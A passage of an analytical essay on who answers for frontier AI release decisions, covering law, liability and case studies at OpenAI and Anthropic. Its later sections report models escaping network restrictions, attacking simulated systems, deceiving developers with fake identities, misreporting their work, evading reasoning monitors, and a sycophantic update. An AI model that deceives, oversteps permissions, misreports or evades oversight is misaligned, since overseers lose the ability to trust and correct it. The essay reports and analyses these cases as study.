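They also concede that none of the theories they draw on shows that their measures will work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it. British regulators have applied the idea to banks since 2016, requiring them to assign responsibilities to named senior managers. But banks are more familiar than frontier AI, and their regulators can force them to comply.

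### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on the readings in the control room. Elish argues that blaming operators, even when they have made mistakes, can hide the mistakes of the people who designed their work.

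A company could easily build a crumple zone for its releases by making one employee take the blame for decisions she had little control over. Suppose the chief executive sets the launch date and the testing budget. The company appoints a "release owner", gives her a ten-page summary two days before the launch, and lets her know that her predecessor left soon after asking for a delay. She signs the approval. When something goes wrong, the company publishes her name and dismisses her, while the chief executive only expresses disappointment.

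Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee this. They want a name on the record so that committees don't obscure who made a decision, "not to hold one person responsible for a failure of the whole institution". After a serious failure, a review would examine both the named person's decision and the conditions in which she worked. They also admit that a complex failure won't always trace back to one decision or one person. People may choose whatever is easiest to defend if they face too much personal exposure, and can ignore being named if they face too little.

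Elish's objection applies much less to a chief executive. The operators at Three Mile Island had not designed the control room, whereas a chief executive largely decides how much time, money and independence the evaluators get. The objection applies more to a delegate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer falls somewhere between the two, because the officer must approve each Risk Report but the chief executive may be able to replace the officer.

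The two forms of the view are therefore complementary. A company should name the person who made the release decision, even if it accepts blame itself, and it should still answer for the conditions in which she decided.

### Whom the new laws can fine

The law mostly holds the company responsible. In September 2025, California became the first American state to make safety frameworks legally binding. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally.

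California law lets developers decide most of what their safety frameworks say. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones, which are harder to break.

The framework must also cover the company's "internal governance practices". A developer might respond by saying who approves releases, but the law doesn't require it to name anyone. If a company breaks its framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from it per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

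The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a late amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any after that.

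New York requires each large developer to name three people, but only as contacts for official inquiries. The law also preserves the developer's right to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for a harm. Defendants ordinarily have this right, and a court might reject the argument, but a company could still use it to blame a customer, a supplier or one of its own employees.

Illinois goes furthest toward checking who is in charge. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework requirements and assess its internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could use the word "empowerment" to ask whether the person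 in charge has ever been able to delay a launch. The lead auditor must personally sign the audit, but the law doesn't require any executive to sign a release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, agree to write and follow a framework. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply.

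Under the code, signatories should also divide responsibility for systemic risk among people who oversee it, people who own it, people who support and monitor the work, and people who check that this is done. The suggested owners include executives whose work creates the risk, such as a head of research or a head of product. On that model, Kestrel's head of products was a natural owner of the risk, and the fault in the story would be that nobody with separate responsibility for oversight did anything about her decision.

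| | Must the company follow a published framework? | Who pays for a violation? | Must it assign responsibility internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, since January 2026 | The developer, up to $1 million each time | It must describe its governance practices |
| New York | Yes, from January 2027 | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same, and it must name contacts for inquiries |
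| Illinois | Yes, from January 2028 | The developer, up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same, and an auditor must assess who is in charge |
| European Union | Yes, if it signed the code | The developer, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if it signed the code |

European fines could be much larger than American ones. A company with $10 billion in turnover could owe up to $300 million in Europe for breaking the Act, a hundred times the largest single penalty in New York. But no executive would owe any of these fines personally.

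Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Its main effect on responsibility may be to make it harder for a director to claim that AI safety was a technical matter for the staff.

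### Complying with the framework as a legal defence

A developer that follows its framework meets its duty to do so in all three states, but it could still be liable for negligence, because each law leaves existing legal duties in place. A private lawsuit would have to rely on those duties because, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, New York and Illinois expressly bar private people from suing under their new laws, and California reserves its civil penalties to the attorney general.

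In a negligence case, the court usually asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues discuss a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. The tugboats had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could save. Similarly, a developer can't win just by showing that its framework resembled everyone else's. If an identity check would lose the developer a few customers but would have stopped an attack on several hospitals, a court might find it unreasonable to leave the check out, even though no framework required one.

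A framework would still be useful evidence. A company that carefully followed a sensible one would look much better than a company with none. If a company ignored its own framework, the other side could use that as strong evidence against it. Kierans and colleagues think that voluntary standards already have some legal force because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable.

European law gives the code a somewhat stronger role. A developer can rely on the code to show that it meets the Act's duties on systemic risk, and the Commission considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Private claims for damages, however, depend largely on national law and general product liability rules. The European Union abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The White House accord provides no legal defence of its own, although a company could cite compliance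 with it as evidence of care.

### How the law can still reach a person

Executives can be liable for what they did themselves, which in California includes harmful conduct they directed or authorised, but they aren't liable for everything their company does. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman put up outdoor lights at her home after a burglary. The directors of her housing association ordered her to take them down, and an intruder attacked her on the night she switched them off. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally. It asked what they knew about the danger and whether a sensible person who knew it would have done the same.

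The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, have sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. In a complaint filed in San Francisco that August, they allege that Altman hurried the release of GPT-4o and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. They also sued ten unidentified employees who allegedly took part in the decision. In November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT. No court had ruled by then on whether Altman could be personally liable.

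*Raine v. OpenAI* matters for release decisions whatever its outcome, because the parents are trying to hold a chief executive liable for how he approved a launch. To succeed, they would have to prove what he did and that it helped cause their son's death. Compliance with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would be a weak defense, since the framework is about catastrophes and contains little that applies to a vulnerable teenager. It might be a stronger defense in a case about biological weapons, but a court could still ask whether the executive knew of a danger that the framework missed.

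Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, courts in some fields can convict an executive of a crime that she neither committed nor knew about, if she had the authority to prevent it and failed to. In *United States v. Park* (1975), federal inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. John Park, its president, said that he had asked the responsible staff to deal with the problem and couldn't have done anything more constructive. But inspectors had already warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia, so he had reason to know that his system of delegation was failing. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250.

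Park's defence is close to "I followed the framework". Under this doctrine, having a good procedure isn't enough, and an executive generally has to show that she was powerless to prevent the violation. The doctrine applies mainly to laws on food, medicines, pollution and similar public dangers. The three state AI laws impose civil penalties on companies and don't create a crime that an executive could be convicted of under it. A legislature that wanted chief executives to check the evaluators' work more closely could borrow the doctrine, but it would risk deterring careful people who would do the job well.

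Directors have a duty to oversee their company. Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, holds directors liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or set one up and then deliberately ignore its warnings. In 2023, a Delaware court confirmed that officers have a similar duty within their own areas. These claims are hard to prove because a shareholder has to show bad faith, which means more than carelessness. Any damages usually go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

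Courts sometimes let such claims proceed. Blue Bell, an American company that made only ice cream, caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 in which three people died. When a shareholder sued, the directors pointed out that the company had followed food safety regulations and had its own safety manuals. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019 because none of this showed that the board itself had any system for monitoring food safety.

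An AI developer's framework would give its directors a better defence than Blue Bell's directors had, if they get real information through it and act on it. But the new laws may make oversight claims easier to bring. Delaware courts are more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a bad business risk, and breaking the framework is now illegal in California. California also requires large developers to pass anonymous safety reports from staff to their officers and directors every quarter. A director who received two reports that Kestrel's account monitoring was too slow, and asked no questions, could no longer claim that she hadn't been told.

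## What the frameworks settled in actual release decisions

Outsiders judging a real release often have a company blog post and the recollections of a few former employees, but seldom evidence as clear as two written warnings about the same fault. They can still ask what the written rules required, whether the company followed them, who decided, who objected, and what anyone has admitted since.

The answers may still not show whether the decision was good, since a company can follow the rules and still be wrong, or break a rule without causing harm.

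### Late tests and skipped approvals

Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing tests in 2024 is a good example of a harmless breach, because by its account meeting the deadline would have meant worse tests. Anthropic also admitted changing the tasks it used to measure how well models work on their own. It considered the new tasks a better test, but its policy named the old ones and arguably had to be updated first.

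A more concerning item on Anthropic's list is that some of the tests lacked a technique called best-of-N, in which a model attempts a task several times and the evaluators keep its best answer. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. It will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Leaving out the technique can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its internal report and thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. It may well be right, although it was assessing its own breach.

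Skipping an approval is more serious than finishing a test late. In 2022, a year before OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. The two companies had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major new models before their release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft said the board had approved it later.

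OpenAI's directors learned of this by accident. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Sam Altman, that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting and asked whether they knew about the breach in India. By her account, Altman had not mentioned it during the meeting.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety policy at OpenAI until 2024, testified about the India test in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She did not think the model had posed much of a risk, but she worried that a company needs to get used to following its safety procedures reliably before its models become more dangerous. This view seems right. The release was probably not dangerous, but whoever approved it had no authority to decide that, and nobody had asked the people who did.

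The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, is about whether the model had to go through the joint safety board. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said it didn't. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that. In recorded testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Murati confirmed that Altman had told her this about a new model and that, as far as she knew, it wasn't true.

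Her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but it is one person's account of a private conversation and can't establish whether Altman lied or had misunderstood something a lawyer said. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, also testified that he had written a long memo accusing Altman of repeated dishonesty. But he had relied largely on material from Murati, so his account is only partly independent of hers. A law firm that reviewed Altman's brief removal in November 2023 for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety.

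Whoever is right about the conversation, the episode shows a weakness in any approval rule, which is that somebody must first decide which releases are important enough to need approval. Under OpenAI's present framework, that person decides whether a deployment is "significant". Someone who wrongly classes a model as a minor update has in effect approved it without seeing any test results, and without anyone thinking of it as a release decision.

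### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI already had a written safety framework when it launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The framework required tests for several catastrophic dangers and allowed a release only if the model scored "medium" or lower on all of them. It set no minimum time for testing.

That July, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, a page of news coverage from the time, quotes a spokesperson who said the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety, and adds that another company representative acknowledged a compressed review.

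Both sides therefore agree that the review was short but disagree about whether it was too short. OpenAI's assessment, published in August, rated GPT-4o medium risk overall because of its ability to persuade people, and low risk in the other categories. The framework allowed release at that rating. In September 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that staff had lacked time to double-check their work and that a later analysis had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's standard allowed. That report conflicts with the published rating, and outsiders can't check either against the underlying results.

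A team can run every required test in a week if it works long enough hours, but it loses the time to follow up strange results. A framework that lists tests without saying how long they should take doesn't protect that time. So the person who chose the launch date has more to explain than the evaluators do, even if the company complied in full. Adam Raine's parents allege in their lawsuit that Altman chose the date, but they have yet to prove it.

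### The update that passed its checks

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions, and agreed with users who were angry or full of doubt. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two explanations, the fuller one on 2 May under the title *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

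OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and the model becomes more likely to give the kind of answer that scores well. The score combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

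An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, so the weighting can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one.

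The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The results of automated tests of its abilities and behaviour looked good, and so did those of the safety tests. In an A/B test, a comparison on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each model before launch felt that this one was slightly off.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers had a vague objection. It released the update, and wrote afterwards that this was "the wrong call". It also admitted that its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the problem for some time.

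Accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But in November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users. Employees told them the team had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. If this is right, the decision-makers had a specific warning and not just a feeling to go on, which weakens their excuse.

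One can defend the launch. Some tester will dislike almost any update, so a company that waited for everyone to be happy would rarely release anything, and OpenAI could reverse this release within days. A decision is also easy to call wrong once it has turned out badly.

However, the favourable A/B test was poor evidence against the testers' concern, because people tend to like flattery. If 80% of real improvements and 80% of merely flattering updates would win such a test, a win doesn't help the company tell which kind it has. OpenAI could have worked this out before the launch, and a week's delay to write a proper test would have done it little harm. The decision was therefore poor on the evidence available at the time.

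The *Preparedness Framework* had almost nothing to do with this update. It covers catastrophic risks, and the new version OpenAI had published ten days earlier no longer tracked persuasion, probably the nearest category. The checks that the update passed were part of OpenAI's ordinary launch process. An evaluator who ran them all correctly would have done her job, but the only people who noticed the problem were relying on their own impression of the model.

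Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad "personality" as reasons to block a launch even when the numbers look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to add tests for sycophancy. In effect, this gave personal judgment a formal place in the process. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the mistake as a company, but in its explanation it did not identify the person who had weighed the testers' unease against the numbers.

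### Safeguards before certainty

A few weeks later, Anthropic faced a similar choice with a much worse possible outcome, and took the more cautious option. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It still applied the stronger safeguards meant for models past that threshold, and described this as precautionary and provisional.

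The test results were hard to interpret. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to the model scored about two and a half times as well as those who had only the internet. The difference is worrying, but a good plan is still far from a weapon. Anthropic had been able to conclude that earlier models were clearly below the threshold, but it could no longer conclude that about this one.

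The policy helped by putting the burden of proof on those who wanted weaker safeguards. Anthropic could strengthen the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without first having to show that the model was dangerous. The rules at the time gave the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, so in this case outsiders know whom to ask about it.

Preparation also made caution easier. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for these safeguards, including programs that screen conversations as they happen, slower monitoring that looks for threats afterwards, and a procedure for quickly blocking any method of getting around the protections. By May 2025 it had most of this ready, so it could release the model on time with better protection. A company that had prepared nothing would have had to delay the release or accept more risk.

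A change that Anthropic made to its policy on 14 May, eight days before the release, makes the decision look slightly less impressive. The stronger safeguards include a security standard meant to stop people from stealing the model. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the standard had to cover. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may simply have been an honest description of what the company could defend against. But it also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, which a check of only the company's compliance on 22 May would not have revealed.

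### The pauses of August 2026

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI slowed its work in two ways, for different reasons.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold for longer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. No capability threshold required this pause, and OpenAI wrote that it now needed an approach that went beyond its framework.

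OpenAI's slowdown of work on Astra, the model it was preparing to release, was more closely connected to its framework. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and said the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework and quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

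The framework requires a halt in development only once a model reaches Critical. OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra had reached that level, but it acted on the possibility, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI stopped only part of the work. On 18 August, some of Astra's training was continuing under stricter controls, while many other tasks were still waiting.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. That was little time to develop and test protections for a level of danger that no earlier OpenAI model had reached, especially since the framework had never specified those protections. Anthropic had spent at least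 seven months preparing for its equivalent decision.

OpenAI did publish evidence for its conclusion. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. In simulated tasks where attacking the surrounding systems offered a shortcut, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models without some of their usual protections, so the tests measured the models' own tendencies.

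On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes the findings, which include the model's use of fake identities to deceive software developers. The report weakens one part of the case for releasing Astra, which was that it had never misbehaved in OpenAI's own tests. But the institute had switched off OpenAI's protections against hacking, and Astra often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so the report doesn't show that the released product would attack anyone, or that the person who approved it ignored a known danger.

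OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every training run or test in which a model could use tools. According to The Next Web, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that nobody had been monitoring the model in the July incident because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is one of the few cases in which a named executive has publicly explained a specific failure. OpenAI's written announcements about the pauses list only "OpenAI" as their author.

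One of the new rules gives staff the power to stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the company calls in its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It makes sense for the company to stop first and investigate afterwards because a mistaken pause in a training run wastes only some time and computing power, whereas giving several people a veto over a launch would block many safe models.

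The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports OpenAI's account of a larger stop in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A model in training got around network restrictions on 20 September, according to OpenAI, and the company then had to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Anthropic considered much the same situation in August and decided not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough to continue. It may have been right, since its measures were different and the models in the July incident were not its own. By November, however, it too had delayed a stage of training to improve safety, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas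 demais para serem lançadas* (2026) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal* the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it was more deceptive than OpenAI would accept and went beyond what users had asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

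*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI judged the model on whether it stayed within its task and permissions, and on how it reported its work to the user. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

That standard differs from a capability threshold. The complaint was about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved. OpenAI did not announce that the model could do something new and dangerous, and it has published no figure for how much deception is too much. The decision can be linked to the framework, because OpenAI's safeguards for Critical models must address unauthorised actions by the model itself. But Jain's explanation sounds more like the judgment OpenAI wished it had made in 2025, which was to withhold the flattering update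 because the model behaved badly.

Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI did not say who had made it. Formally, it belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. Who made the decision matters less when it is cautious, since nobody is looking for someone to blame, but the public would have known just as little about a less cautious one.

The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse to launch a finished product. It came one day before the company's annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He is unconvinced that the announcement was a publicity stunt to make the technology sound powerful, partly because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. He thinks OpenAI made the correct choice, but he objects to a private company making this decision at all, because its competitors have every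 reason to take advantage of its caution.

The decision applied only to release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. OpenAI also planned to keep building on the same underlying model, according to Jackson. The worst known incident that summer involved an unreleased model, so it is fair to ask why the bar for internal use should be lower.

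OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the previous version to establish stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report on the new model makes it hard to tell how much of the problem remained. The report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

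GPT-6.1 Astra had failed on two things, one of which was how it reported its work. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the older model that OpenAI had already released, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra. Perhaps the new safeguards also made up for the remaining weakness. But OpenAI never published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed or whether the company lowered it. The person who approved GPT-6.2 Astra should be able to explain why it was released when GPT-6.1 Astra was not.

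### The cases side by side

| Case | What the rules required | Did the company follow them? | Who decided | Known objections | What anyone later admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, 2024 | Tests every three months, with specified methods | Not entirely | Unnamed staff | None public | Anthropic listed its own breaches |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Approval by the joint safety board | No | Someone at Microsoft | An employee alerted an OpenAI director | Microsoft confirmed the missing review after a denial |
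| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Review by the joint safety board, if the rule applied | Disputed | Unclear | Murati checked Altman's claim with a lawyer | Nothing public |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Tests, and a score of medium or lower | Apparently | OpenAI's leaders | Anonymous staff, in the press | OpenAI conceded a compressed review |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's ordinary launch checks | Yes | Unnamed people at OpenAI | Some expert testers | OpenAI called the launch a mistake |
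| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Stronger safeguards for models past a threshold | Yes, before confirming the threshold | Amodei and Kaplan, under the policy | None public | Anthropic said the safeguards might prove unnecessary |
| Astra, 2026 | A halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified safeguards, and sufficient safeguards before release | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Unnamed people at OpenAI | None public | OpenAI admitted gaps in its earlier monitoring |
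| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No published pass mark for the behaviour at issue | Not applicable, since OpenAI held the model back | Unnamed people at OpenAI, with Jain explaining | None public | OpenAI said the model fell short |

### What outsiders can't see

"None public" is the least informative entry in the table because it could mean that everyone agreed, that somebody objected and persuaded the others, or that somebody objected and was overruled. OpenAI doesn't routinely publish the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so outsiders can't tell how often the group has advised against a release or how often leaders have overruled it. Doubts that people kept to themselves wouldn't appear even in the company's own files.

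The public cases are also a biased sample. Companies announce decisions that make them look careful, and bad decisions tend to come out when they cause visible trouble or a former employee talks. OpenAI's directors might never have heard about the India test if someone had not mentioned it to one of them in a hallway. If a company quietly abandoned a model after an evaluator objected, the case would probably not appear in any public list, although it would be the best evidence that objections work. In November 2026, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people who knew of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Exame. Employees said that some unreleased models might never reach the public. If so, people at both companies may be making important decisions in favor of caution that outsiders will never be able to assess.

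Lawyers in Musk's case asked about GPT-4 Turbo because Altman's honesty mattered to their argument, not to find out whether the model was safe. Public accounts of the sworn testimony don't show what the joint safety board would have asked if it had reviewed the model, or whether any answer would have changed the release.

Outsiders also cannot reconstruct what a particular person knew on a particular day, and blame often depends on that. OpenAI's internal messages from the week of the flattering update could probably show how clearly the testers had warned about it, but the company has not released them.

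## What staff who object can do, and what has happened to them

Even if OpenAI published those messages, they would show only what people knew. Blame also depends on what people could safely have done about it. An evaluator who kept quiet about a serious fault is easy to criticise if she could have reported it in ten minutes and gone back to work. If the last colleague who spoke up lost his job, she had less real control over the release, because using her influence might have ended her career. She may still be partly to blame, but whoever made it dangerous to speak up is also to blame.

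Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for staff who want to report a problem. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not done so by late January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps AI employees raise concerns. Google DeepMind may have a good internal policy, but outsiders can't check it and job candidates can't compare it with the published ones.

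### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

Anthropic first published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework in December 2025, and revised it in March 2026 after rewriting the framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the original version. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, though research partners and organisations that test its models also seem able to use it. They can report anonymously through a tool called NAVEX.

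Anthropic staff send reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if the report concerns the officer's own conduct. This exception could matter often, because the officer and the chief executive jointly approve every Risk Report. A complaint that they approved one without the required evidence is therefore partly a complaint about the officer. The president is a better recipient, but is still an executive of the company that wants to release the model.

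Anthropic treats internal reports of a breach as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law the company had in mind, which matters to anyone who might need to sue. Promises in an American company's internal policy usually aren't enforceable by themselves, since most employment contracts let the company dismiss people at will. Anthropic also promised to check how well the policy works through internal and external reviews, which AIWI thinks no other leading developer had publicly done. Figures on how many people reported something, and how many of them still worked there a year later, would be more reassuring than the promise.

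The policy covers only suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic told AIWI's readers that separate, unpublished policies deal with other kinds of misconduct, but gave no further details. Because the policy is limited to breaches, a change to the framework can change what employees can report under it. If Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards in January 2026, an employee could have reported a breach. After version 3.0 dropped the commitment against such releases in February, the same release might have broken no rule, although it would have been just as dangerous.

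### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy is broader. Under the version dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), anyone who works for the company, including contractors, can raise an "AI Safety Concern", which is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Such concerns include breaches of the *Preparedness Framework*, gaps in a launch process and weak protection against known misuse. If a product manager removed an identity check that an engineer's filter depended on, the engineer could therefore report the removal, even if no rule required the check.

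OpenAI's next step depends on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, meaning a violation of law or company policy, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to establish what happened. OpenAI aims to acknowledge such a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. A safety concern gets a lighter review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can then take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already dealt with it.

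It is hard to tell which process applies when someone breaches OpenAI's framework. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern, and its definition of misconduct includes "intentional" violations of its safety policies and any violation of the law. An evaluator who forgot to run a required test would therefore seem to have caused a safety concern without committing misconduct. But California requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so forgetting the test might also break the law, which would make it misconduct and call for a full investigation.

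A compliance team can't be expected to redo the biology, but it can reasonably ask whether the right person had enough information. In the hypothetical case of Kestrel, the review would help if nobody had told the head of products about the two reviewers' objection to the six-hour delay. But if she had read their objection and rejected it, the compliance team could correctly find that an authorised person had made an informed decision, and the model would stay on sale.

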